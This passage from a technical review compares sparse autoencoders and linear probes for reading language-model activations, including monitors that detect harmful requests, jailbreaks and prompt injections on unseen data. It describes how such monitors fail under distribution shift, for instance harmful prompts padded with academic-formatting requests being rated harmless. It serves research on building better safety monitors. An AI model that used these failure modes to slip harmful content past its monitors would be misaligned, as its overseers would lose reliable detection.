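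### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means the activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, y = Wz. Linear accessibility means each concept i also has a probe vector bᵢ whose score bᵢᵀy stays within a small error ε of zᵢ for every input with at most k active concepts. The concepts in the three-concept example are linearly represented but not linearly accessible.

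The probe for concept i responds to concept j with strength bᵢᵀwⱼ, so accessibility requires each probe to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* concepts' directions. The concept directions themselves can be close together. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every probe is nearly orthogonal to its own concept's direction, an extreme example of the earlier observation that the best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering.

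The cost of linear access comes from errors that add up. With k concepts active, the probe picks up a little from each, and in the worst case all these errors have the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each overlap must be below ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log m / d), so d has to be about k² log m / ε². Garg and colleagues prove that no arrangement does much better:

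- Any readout, including nonlinear ones: about k · log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classical result of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements.
- Linear readouts: at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) dimensions are necessary.

For a million concepts with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A common residual stream size, 4,096, lies between the two. These estimates are rough because the unknown constants in the formulas are set to 1. At 4,096 dimensions, the same formulas allow about 540 active concepts for nonlinear recovery and about 38 for linear recovery, so linear probes would suffice if fewer than 38 concepts were active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that the number of active concepts in a real activation is unknown.

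The linear bound is also a worst case over all concepts and all combinations of them. A monitor has to detect only one concept, on the inputs that actually occur, which may require far fewer dimensions.

Garg and colleagues extend the bound to concepts that are either present or absent, and to readouts that add an offset and then apply an increasing nonlinear function. A ReLU latent in an SAE is a readout of this kind, so a single latent is subject to much the same limit as a linear probe.

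Nonlinear recovery has a condition of its own, which is that W must not send two different sparse codes to the same activation. The usual guarantee is the restricted isometry property. It requires W to roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most s nonzero entries:

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

The difference between two codes with k active entries has at most 2k nonzero entries. If the property holds for s = 2k with δ below 1, W can't map that difference to zero, so the two codes give different activations. Random matrices have this property with high probability once d is about k · log(m/k). The three-concept example lacks it for k = 2. There, the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same activation, and we can tell them apart only because negative strengths aren't allowed.

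### Finding the code

Given a dictionary W and one activation y, sparse coding looks for the code h that minimizes

½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where the second term is an L1 penalty. FISTA, the algorithm that Barin-Pacela and colleagues use, does this separately for each activation:

1. Start with every entry of h at zero.
2. Compute y − Wh, the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained.
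3. Multiply it by Wᵀ to get its overlap with each column of the dictionary, and change each entry of h by η times that overlap. The step size η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW.
4. Move every entry toward zero by ηλ, and set an entry to zero if it would cross zero. This step makes the code sparse.
5. Go a little further in the direction of the last change, which speeds up convergence, and repeat from step 2.

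In the three-concept example with concepts 1 and 2 active, the overlaps in the first round are (0.5, 0.5, −1). With η = 2/3, λ = 0.03, no negative strengths and no extra push in step 5, the code becomes (0.31, 0.31, 0). The first two entries then both rise to 0.52, then 0.66, and eventually 0.94, while the third stays at zero. The penalty keeps them below 1. If the dictionary is right, the procedure does not depend on which concepts appeared together in training.

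An SAE replaces the repeated steps with a single pass through its encoder. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the computation done once in training serves all later inputs. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code for the same activation. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to find an optimal code every time.

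O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a standard encoder, made of a linear map and a simple nonlinear function, isn't expressive enough to always recover the code, even when sparse coding could recover it exactly. In the three-concept example, the strength of concept 1 is y₁ + y₂/√3 when it appears with concept 2, and y₁ − y₂/√3 when it appears with concept 3. A ReLU latent applies one linear formula wherever it is above zero, so it can't be right in both cases. FISTA gets both right because it takes the other active concepts into account.

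*The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun et al., 2026) proposes an SAE that groups latents by the angles between them and shares inference among similar latents. This is a compromise between using a single encoder and running a new optimization for every input.

### The held-out combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested these ideas on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts. They drew W at random and made k concepts active in each example, with strengths uniform between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether concept 1's strength exceeded one half. When concept 1 was active, the other active concepts came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the OOD test. Training examples without concept 1 drew from all the other concepts, so every concept in the test had appeared in training and only the combinations were new.

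Concept 1 is active in every OOD example, and its strength is above the threshold in half of them. Detecting only its presence is therefore no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. To do better, a readout has to measure the concept's strength.

| Method | Dictionary | How it gets the code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | Reads the activation directly |
| SAE (four types) | Learned together with the encoder | The SAE's encoder |
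| Frozen decoder | The SAE's | FISTA, starting from zero |
| Refined | The SAE's | FISTA, starting from the SAE's latents |
| DL-FISTA | Learned by alternating between FISTA and updates of the dictionary | FISTA |
| Oracle | The true W | FISTA |

They trained the same kind of logistic classifier on each method's codes. They also measured how well the codes matched the true concepts by pairing each concept with one entry of the code and averaging the correlations over the pairs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery apart from the order and scale of the entries.

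With ten active concepts and 5,000 training examples, the oracle reached an OOD accuracy of about 0.97 for every number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, so superposition alone doesn't make the task impossible. DL-FISTA scored 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe, but scored lower than the probe when there were many more concepts. The SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

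More data helped only some of the methods. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, DL-FISTA's recovery score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. With 1,000 examples, its OOD accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. The ReLU and TopK SAEs' recovery scores stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse. All three SAEs had lower accuracy than the linear probe.

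The choice of 47 dimensions favours sparse coding. The compressed-sensing formula gives this number for ten active concepts out of 100, with a constant of 2. The formula for linear recovery, with a constant of 1, gives 100 dimensions, which would mean no superposition. The experiment therefore tests the linear probe in a setting where theory predicts it will do poorly. The data also fit the sparse linear model perfectly, with no noise and a random W, which is close to ideal for compressed sensing. The experiment shows that the predicted failure can happen, but not how often it happens in a language model.

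### Dictionary or encoder?

An SAE could fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder uses a good dictionary badly. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The SAEs' recovery scores hardly changed, staying at about 0.15 to 0.4, while DL-FISTA, with its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's latents made no difference after 100 rounds, as expected for an objective with a single minimum.

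The dictionary's columns had about the right length but pointed in the wrong directions. Substituting the true lengths didn't help. TopK was an exception at small scale. With 100 concepts, its columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and DL-FISTA needed about 45 fewer rounds of dictionary learning when it started from TopK's dictionary.

The encoders also made errors. With ten of 5,000 concepts active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents and the JumpReLU SAE about 300, nearly all of them wrong. The TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, but only 3% of them were correct.

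Barin-Pacela and colleagues have published opposite conclusions from this work. In the abstract in the 2026 UAI proceedings, they attribute the SAEs' failure mainly to amortisation and report that per-sample inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In another version of the paper, which contains the swap experiment above, they name the dictionary as the main fault. The swap results support the second conclusion, although the main comparison did not use the best value of FISTA's penalty λ. At a better value and with 5,000 concepts, FISTA raised the recovery score on some SAE dictionaries from about 0.25 to 0.4. That closed roughly a fifth of the gap to the oracle's best score of about 0.95.

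Another of their experiments shows that a stronger encoder can fit the training combinations without learning the general rule. In a three-concept setting, they gave the SAE's encoder an extra layer of 256 units. It then recovered the concepts almost perfectly on the training pairs but was completely wrong on the new pair, because it described every activation with combinations from the training data. A small amortisation gap in training is therefore weak evidence about the gap on new combinations.

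The dictionary problem also looks partly like a shortage of data. With 5,000 concepts, DL-FISTA didn't find the right directions either: its columns had cosine similarities of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. But there were only 5,000 training examples with ten active concepts each, so each concept appeared only about ten times. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data for 100 concepts, more data solved the problem for DL-FISTA but not for the SAEs. It is an open question whether the SAEs' disadvantage persists at the scale of real dictionaries, which train on billions of tokens.

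### When data determine a dictionary

Even unlimited data may not be enough to find the right dictionary, because no method can separate two concepts that always occur together. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that the dictionary is unique when concepts occur in sufficiently varied combinations and no competing dictionary has fewer entries or shorter codes. The result allows for a smaller dictionary only if some of its codes are at least twice as long.

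They also work out what happens if one concept appears only in the company of another, as concept 1 does with concept 2 in the three-concept training data. Then

z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ = z₁(w₁ − a·w₂) + (z₂ + a·z₁)w₂

for any a. If a is zero or more, no strength is negative and the number of active entries is the same on both sides. A dictionary with the column w₁ − a·w₂ therefore explains the training data as well as the true one. On a text with concepts 1 and 3, it needs an extra entry to cancel the unwanted part of w₂. As with the pairs of latents that build PC1, an L1 penalty on unit-length columns favours the true version and a TopK limit doesn't.

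SAEs trained on real models agree with one another more than one might expect from the synthetic failures. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different datasets, 26% to 59% of the directions matched. For principal components, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%, so SAE directions depend much less on the choice of dataset than PCA directions do.

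That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a dictionary on data it wasn't trained on. However, Peng and colleagues counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of 45 degrees between them. In most comparisons, more than half of the directions had no match. Two dictionaries can also agree and both be wrong, because the same training method can produce the same errors twice.

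### Language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also applied DL-FISTA to two language models. For Pythia-70M, they learned a dictionary of 2,048 entries from 50,000 tokens and evaluated it with probes on eight text classification datasets. For Gemma-2-2B, they used 16,384 entries on the residual stream at layer 12. These tests show that the method runs on real activations at this scale. But the test examples came from the same distributions as the training examples, so they don't test the central claim about new combinations. The true concepts in these models are also unknown, so the oracle comparison from the synthetic test isn't possible.

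Real activations may not fit the model y = Wz with a sparse z, for several reasons. The massive activations described earlier put most of the variance along one direction that has little to do with the text's content. Some concepts may not be single directions. *Beyond Decodability* reports that in vision models, a linear probe can often read concepts from a representation that is not a linear sum of parts, and that such models fail on new combinations. Linear structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse. Without that structure, the failure comes from the model's representation, and a better dictionary couldn't fix it.

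A trained W may also be worse than a random one for the very combinations that matter. Elhage and colleagues' small networks often stored two features in one dimension by pointing them in opposite directions. This works well if the two are rarely active together, but when both are active at the same strength, they cancel and no readout can recover them. If language models do the same, some new combinations of concepts will be unreadable even with the true dictionary and perfect inference.

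On real tasks, dense probes usually do better than SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones did not consistently improve results. This doesn't refute superposition, because a linear probe can succeed on one concept even when linear readouts can't recover every concept. In the synthetic data, linear readouts ranked a positive example of the one labelled concept above a negative one about 93% of the time, even when their recovery score across all concepts had dropped to 0.07. Current SAEs are also a weak test of sparse coding if their dictionaries are as poor as the synthetic ones. A commenter on the LessWrong post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* notes that if a concept is not sparse at the chosen layer, a k-sparse probe's performance drops far more than that of a dense probe, which can combine many weak cues.

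The success of dense probes is evidence against the stronger claim that linear probes are inadequate for practical monitoring. The theory predicts large failures when many concepts are active at once and the target concept appears alongside concepts it was never paired with in training. If dense probes still worked under such shifts, the most likely explanations would be that real activations contain fewer active concepts than the theory's examples assume, or that models represent important concepts in directions with little interference. A direct test would withhold some pairs of concepts from a probe's training data, such as harmful requests in one language, and compare a dense probe with per-sample sparse coding on those pairs.

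## Detecting harmful requests and other properties on new data

A company that deploys a language model needs a monitor that, after training on known attacks, also catches new ones. Linear probes can do this monitoring with little extra compute. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, they reuse activations that the model already computes, so no second language model has to read the text. If a sparse dictionary provides a better basis for reading activations, the benefit should appear when a monitor is applied to new data.

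In most published comparisons, the choice of basis doesn't change generalization. A dense probe on the raw activation usually generalizes at least as well as a probe on SAE latents. Several of the exceptions involve methods that treat each coordinate separately, and those are the methods where the basis can matter in theory.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported on probes that detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability would care about and where SAEs might have an advantage. They labeled each prompt only by what the user requested, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

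The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The OOD set used another collection of harmful requests, prompts that sound toxic but are innocent, and internal chat data. Smith and colleagues then made both sets harder by wrapping some harmful requests in jailbreaks and embedding some harmful-sounding text in innocent tasks, such as counting its words. The training and OOD sets used different jailbreaks and innocent tasks. Where jailbreaks of one type varied in strength, the weaker ones went into training. The final data had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples.

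Using a probe also requires choosing which layer and tokens to read. Layer 20 gave the most reliable results. Taking the maximum over the whole prompt was generally best, but reading only the token that marks the end of the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that the model gathers information about the prompt's harmfulness at that token.

AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data.

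Probes on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training set. Using five latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and probes on about 20 fit the training data and did nearly perfectly on the in-distribution test. On the out-of-distribution data, however, these k-sparse probes were distinctly worse than the dense probe. Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they picked the latents by their mean difference between the classes or with an L1 penalty.

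The original SAEs may have performed worse because they lacked concepts specific to chat, since they were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the old ones on it. Both helped about equally, but finetuning closed only about half the gap. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the finetuning data made no significant difference.

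### What the reconstruction loses

As a control, Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h. Both vectors are in the model's own coordinates, and both probes can use every coordinate. Any difference between the two probes therefore comes from what the SAE changed or left out, not from the basis or the selection of latents.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on in-distribution test | Loss on OOD data |
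|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Finetuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss for the original SAE was about 27 times as large on the OOD data as on the in-distribution test. The information needed for unfamiliar prompts may lie mostly in the reconstruction error. But the in-distribution task was so easy that a probe could lose much information and still rank nearly every pair correctly, so that test may understate the loss. Either way, someone who tested the SAE only on familiar data would have concluded that it was harmless.

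### Why the sparse probes were supposed to win

Smith and colleagues divide what a probe can learn from its training data into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise doesn't generalize even to new examples from the same distribution, and both kinds of probe had evidently learned to ignore it. The out-of-distribution results therefore depend on whether each probe tends to learn the spurious correlations or the true signal.

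They had assumed that harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would give each of these one latent or a small cluster. A sparse probe would then find the right latents and have no room for anything else, while a dense probe could also pick up many faint, misleading cues. They offer four possible reasons why this didn't happen:

1. Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, isn't a simple function of a few concepts. Even a perfect dictionary wouldn't help a sparse probe in that case. They find it surprising, though, that a linear probe would then generalize so well.
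2. The concept is simple, but the SAE learned its components badly.
3. Some of the necessary directions are missing from the dictionary, and the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
4. The misleading cues have latents that are just as clean as those of the true signal, so a preference for few latents doesn't favour the signal.

Smith and colleagues guess that several of these explanations apply at once. A badly learned or incomplete dictionary would be consistent with the synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, where SAEs learned the wrong directions. Clean latents for misleading cues would recreate the situation in the earlier two-dimensional example.

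Some evidence from another property suggests that a useful probe may not correspond to any particular latent. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined a probe on a small Gemma 3 model that distinguishes evaluation prompts from ordinary deployment prompts. The probe was predictive, but no latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with it. Most of the latents that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting. The low similarities are weak evidence by themselves, since a good reading direction need not resemble the concept's own direction. The formatting latents are more worrying, since a sparse probe that selects latents by mean difference would choose them.

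### A hundred other datasets

Harmful intent might be a bad task for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore collected 113 binary classification datasets, on topics ranging from the sport an athlete plays to whether a headline appeared on a front page. They probed the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

With so many datasets and SAEs, it's easy to find cases where some SAE probe beats some baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues instead asked how much a practitioner would gain by having SAE probes available. They call their procedure the "quiver of arrows":

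1. Train five kinds of baseline on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on the top principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
2. Choose the one with the best AUROC on validation data and record its AUROC on test data.
3. Add SAE probes to the set of candidates and choose again in the same way.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

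With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. This is not very surprising, because dense probes already work well when data are plentiful. SAEs were expected to help more in harder conditions. Kantamneni and colleagues cut the training set to as few as two examples, or made one class as rare as 5% of the data, but adding SAE probes still did not improve average performance. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupted the validation data too, they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, which did no better on average.

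A theorem says that a sparse method needs far fewer examples when a label depends on only a few coordinates. If the concepts in these datasets had clean latents of their own, SAE probes should therefore have had a clear lead on small training sets. They didn't, so either most of the concepts don't have such latents, or a dense probe with an L2 penalty also learns them from few examples. The comparison also partly covers PCA, since regression on principal components was one of the baselines. Logistic regression on the full activation was most often the best method under standard conditions.

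The fourth regime was covariate shift, where the inputs change but the meaning of the label stays the same. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets. Three were translated into another language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two were unusually hard versions of grammar and logical inference tests. They again compared logistic regression with one SAE probe, using 300 shifted examples per dataset. The SAE probe often generalized worse.

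To find out why, they took three tasks on which the SAE probe did badly and tried to remove misleading latents from it. One language model described the top eight latents, and another ranked the latents by relevance to the task, with instructions to rank lower any that looked spurious under the shift. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the OOD AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. For the third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight. These gains were small compared with the drop in performance from familiar to shifted data, so spurious latents weren't the main problem.

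The main problem seems to have been that relevant latents stopped working on new data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", one SAE latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French text. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", was accurate for the text used to write it but wrong for French, so a person checking the probe's latents before deployment would probably have approved this one.

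### Answerability

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studies a more abstract property, whether the model has the information to answer a question. That information can be missing in very different ways. A passage may omit the relevant date, an equation may contain a variable with no value, or a question may ask for the age of someone who isn't famous. The researchers trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of passages with questions, and tested them on four other datasets.

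On SQuAD, the best single latents of a Gemma 2 SAE reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for linear probes on the residual stream. Neither method was reliably better on the other datasets. At layer 31, several latents and the linear probe all did well on equations, and a few of the top latents matched the linear probe on a dataset similar to SQuAD. The latents did badly on yes/no questions. On questions about celebrities, the linear probe did badly and some latents did considerably better.

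Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent. Similarly, the k-sparse probes for harmful intent improved more on familiar data than on new data as k increased.

Heindrich and colleagues also found latents at layer 20 that worked well on yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but these weren't the ones that stood out on SQuAD. They conclude that the usual way of searching for latents fails even when good ones exist. This is encouraging evidence for the dictionary, but it doesn't help someone who has no labels from the new domain. It also calls for some caution, because a search through 131,000 latents may turn up one that fits a particular dataset by chance.

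Training on the yes/no questions instead of SQuAD made nearly all results worse. The yes/no set contained only one kind of unanswerable question, made by pairing a question with the passage for a similar question. The choice of training set therefore affected generalization at least as visibly as the choice between raw activations and latents.

### Attacks from unseen datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of monitors on data that differs from their training data. It combines 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests, attempts to extract secrets and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails that an AI agent processes. Fomin merged two of the datasets, leaving 17, then tested on each one after training on the other 16.

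This matters because many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign. A probe that recognizes the style of a dataset then also knows the label. With ordinary cross-validation, a dense probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. On datasets it hadn't seen, its AUROC was 0.912, and a probe on SAE latents reached 0.838. The order wasn't the same for every model:

| Model | Accuracy on unseen datasets: raw activation | SAE latents |
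|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.3% | 76.2% |

Fomin's SAE probes are logistic regressions with an L2 penalty, like the raw ones, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain these differences. For Llama 8B, the raw probe used layer 31 and the SAE probe used layer 27, but a raw probe at layer 27 was just as good. The remaining explanations are that encoding loses information and that the penalty favours different solutions when it applies to latents.

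The averages also obscure large differences between datasets. On Llama 8B, the SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 datasets. Its average was lower mostly because of one large set of prompt injections, on which it got 26% right and the raw probe got 63%. That dataset accounts for more than five of the seven points between their averages. On Llama 70B, the SAE probe detected every attack in another prompt-injection dataset, while the raw probe at the same layer detected 29%. Testing on just one of these datasets could therefore have made either probe look much better than the other.

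Fomin then looked for latents that served as shortcuts. If w_j is the weight of latent j in the full probe and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out of training, the retention of the latent is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

A latent with a retention near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out, while a low or negative retention means the weight depends on a particular dataset. If a retention below 0.5 marks a shortcut, 14 of the top 50 latents in Llama 8B and 22 of the top 50 in Gemma were shortcuts. That cutoff is arbitrary, and the share of shortcuts ranged from 14% to 56% under other reasonable cutoffs.

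These results fit the suggestion that misleading cues have clean latents too. In Llama 8B, a classifier identified the dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy using the SAE latents and 86.4% using the raw activation at the same layer. The SAE classifier had many more inputs, but the cue was clearly still present in the latents. Removing the worst latents wasn't enough to fix the problem. Setting the 14 shortcut latents in Llama 8B to zero changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, and zeroing the 22 in Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin attributes this to other latents making up for the missing ones.

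The cue and the signal also partly share directions in the raw activation. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points on average, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The effect again varied widely by dataset, from a 21-point gain on one prompt-injection dataset to a 34-point loss on another.

### Where the basis does help: pooling and trees

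The probes so far mostly read one token. A harmful passage can occur anywhere in a long prompt, so combining information from all tokens might help. Max-pooling does this by taking each coordinate's largest value across all tokens. Unlike a dense probe, max-pooling gives different results in different bases.

Suppose a text has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). In these coordinates, max-pooling gives (1, 1), which preserves both. In coordinates along the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the same tokens are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and max-pooling gives (0.71, 0.71), which is the same as the first token alone. Max-pooling is useful when each coordinate represents something one might look for in a text, but it can lose information when coordinates mix several things.

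Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that max-pooling was crucial to the performance of SAE probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o but made probes on the raw activation worse. Pooling the SAE's values before the step that sets most of them to zero worked equally well, so the benefit comes from the directions onto which the SAE projects the activation, and the sparsity of the latents at test time contributes nothing. A comparison with random directions would test whether the directions have to be learned or whether any large set would work.

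The in-distribution gain didn't reliably carry over to new data. Tillman and Mossing trained monitors for harassment and violence on English passages and tested them in other languages. They also tested transfer between single messages and conversations. In two of the four cases, pooled SAE probes did worse on the new data than last-token raw probes with the same in-distribution performance, most clearly when the language changed. Tillman and Mossing also tried a PCA-based method, which takes the first principal component of the differences between pairs of activations and needs almost no labels. With plenty of training data, it did worse than the supervised probes, and it never beat asking the model whether the passage was harmful.

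Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024), in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, had reported better results for SAEs on new languages. They trained classifiers to detect prompts related to biological weapons, using a small research model and Claude 3 Sonnet. On synthetic prompts, pooled latents matched or slightly outperformed raw activations. When they translated the prompts into other languages or rewrote them in encodings such as base64, a classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But on prompts written by people, raw activations were slightly better, and reading only the last token worked better than pooling. Bricken and colleagues suggest that pooling may cause overfitting to synthetic data, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

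The SAE used for the 0.96 result was trained mostly on biology text, while Tillman and Mossing's SAE had no training specific to its tasks. This difference could explain why the two teams found opposite effects of translation, but nobody has tested that directly. Bricken and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The results come from one subject area, and Kantamneni and colleagues also object that max-pooling the raw activations is a weak baseline.

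Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one. Their attention-pooled probe learns two vectors, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ aₜ (hₜ · v), where aₜ = softmax over tokens of (hₜ · q)

The vector q determines which tokens matter, and v determines what is read from them. Both enter only through dot products with the activation, so this probe, like a dense one, can be written in any complete basis. On 60 datasets, max-pooling raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but that share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could use attention pooling. Most of the apparent advantage of the SAE's coordinates came from comparing a method that could use the whole text with one that couldn't. Kantamneni and colleagues make the same criticism of *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), which reported that pooled latents beat the baselines on safety-related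 tasks, but used baselines limited to a single token.

Decision trees also depend on the basis, because each branch tests whether one coordinate exceeds a threshold. Bricken and colleagues found that trees on latents outperformed trees on raw activations, as one would expect if latents correspond to concepts. Both performed worse than logistic regression.

The strongest published evidence for using SAE probes on new data also comes from decision trees. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a monitor that finds names, addresses and other personal data in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the monitor was trained on synthetic data, but it had to work on real messages in English and Japanese. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, trained on SAE latents generalized considerably better than the probes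 on raw activations, including attention probes. The type of classifier doesn't fully explain this, since Goodfire also tried logistic regression and boosted trees on raw activations, where boosted trees did best.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, but it openly discusses why its findings differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data may be larger than the shifts in other studies. The task was to label individual tokens, whereas most other studies classified whole prompts. The SAE had only eight times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, which may keep it from splitting a concept into narrow pieces that fail on new data. Much of the text was in Japanese, which the underlying model supports poorly. In a test on the training distribution with only English text, the SAE probe had no advantage.

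### Finding flaws in the data

Latents were more clearly useful before any probe was trained. Early in their project, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca and found one that responded to question marks. All the harmful prompts were instructions, so only Alpaca contained questions. The datasets had other formatting differences, including the closing brackets used as the cue in the earlier two-dimensional example. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before training the probes they compared.

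A dense probe trained on the uncleaned data would presumably have learned the same cues and done worse on the OOD data, so the dense probe's 0.999 is partly due to the SAE. The comparison still shows which probe is better on clean data, but it understates how much the SAE contributed to the project.

Bricken and colleagues found such a cue because one latent responded to it. In their synthetic prompts, requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italics, were more common in harmless examples. When they added requests of this kind to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier on latents and the classifier on raw activations both rated almost all of the prompts as harmless. The raw-activation classifier had learned the cue just as thoroughly, but the cue was harder to see there. When they searched for weaknesses in the same way using individual coordinates of the raw activations, the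 phrases they found hardly affected either classifier. The dictionary was therefore a better basis than the model's own coordinates for finding these weaknesses.

A dense probe can also reveal such cues if one examines the whole probe rather than its individual coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that distinguished human from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 and responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts in the dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's practical advantage is that it separates several cues, while a dense probe shows only their sum.

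Latents can also help when labels are wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that responded to ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels and was often right. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than a dense probe did, because it had far less capacity to fit the errors. Over all sentences, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate.

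### What sparse probing tests

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research, citing their own results and negative results from other teams. Sam Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected to part of their reasoning. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts with nothing missing, a sparse probe on its latents might not generalize much better than a dense probe. In this view, the experiments test the claim that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few reasonable concepts, and that claim could be false however good the SAE is.

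Neel Nanda, who co-wrote both the harmful-intent study and the 113-dataset study, replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent, so it counts against them if linear probes work on this task and SAEs don't. Nanda would have accepted slightly worse results from SAEs, but took the size of the gap to mean that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. Nanda added that this experiment was only one of several reasons for the change of priorities.

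Marks is right about the logic. In the two-dimensional example, the diagonals were a perfect dictionary, and a sparse probe still could not separate the signal from the cue. But the objection applies to the k-sparse probes, not to the probes on reconstructions. Those could use every coordinate and still lost 0.048 on the OOD data, whereas a complete decomposition would have lost nothing. The "living room" latent is also a fault in the dictionary, at least for anyone who wants a latent to represent an idea in any language.

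Another commenter in the discussion that Marks joined suggested that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, close to the labellers' but not identical. An SAE could then correctly find the model's concept, and a sparse probe built on it would still make mistakes wherever the two concepts differ. The commenter proposed judging SAEs by how well they predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

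Marks described a version of the experiment that would be a fair test of interpretability, in which a person who understands the latents decides which ones the classifier may use.

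## Removing a gender cue from a profession classifier

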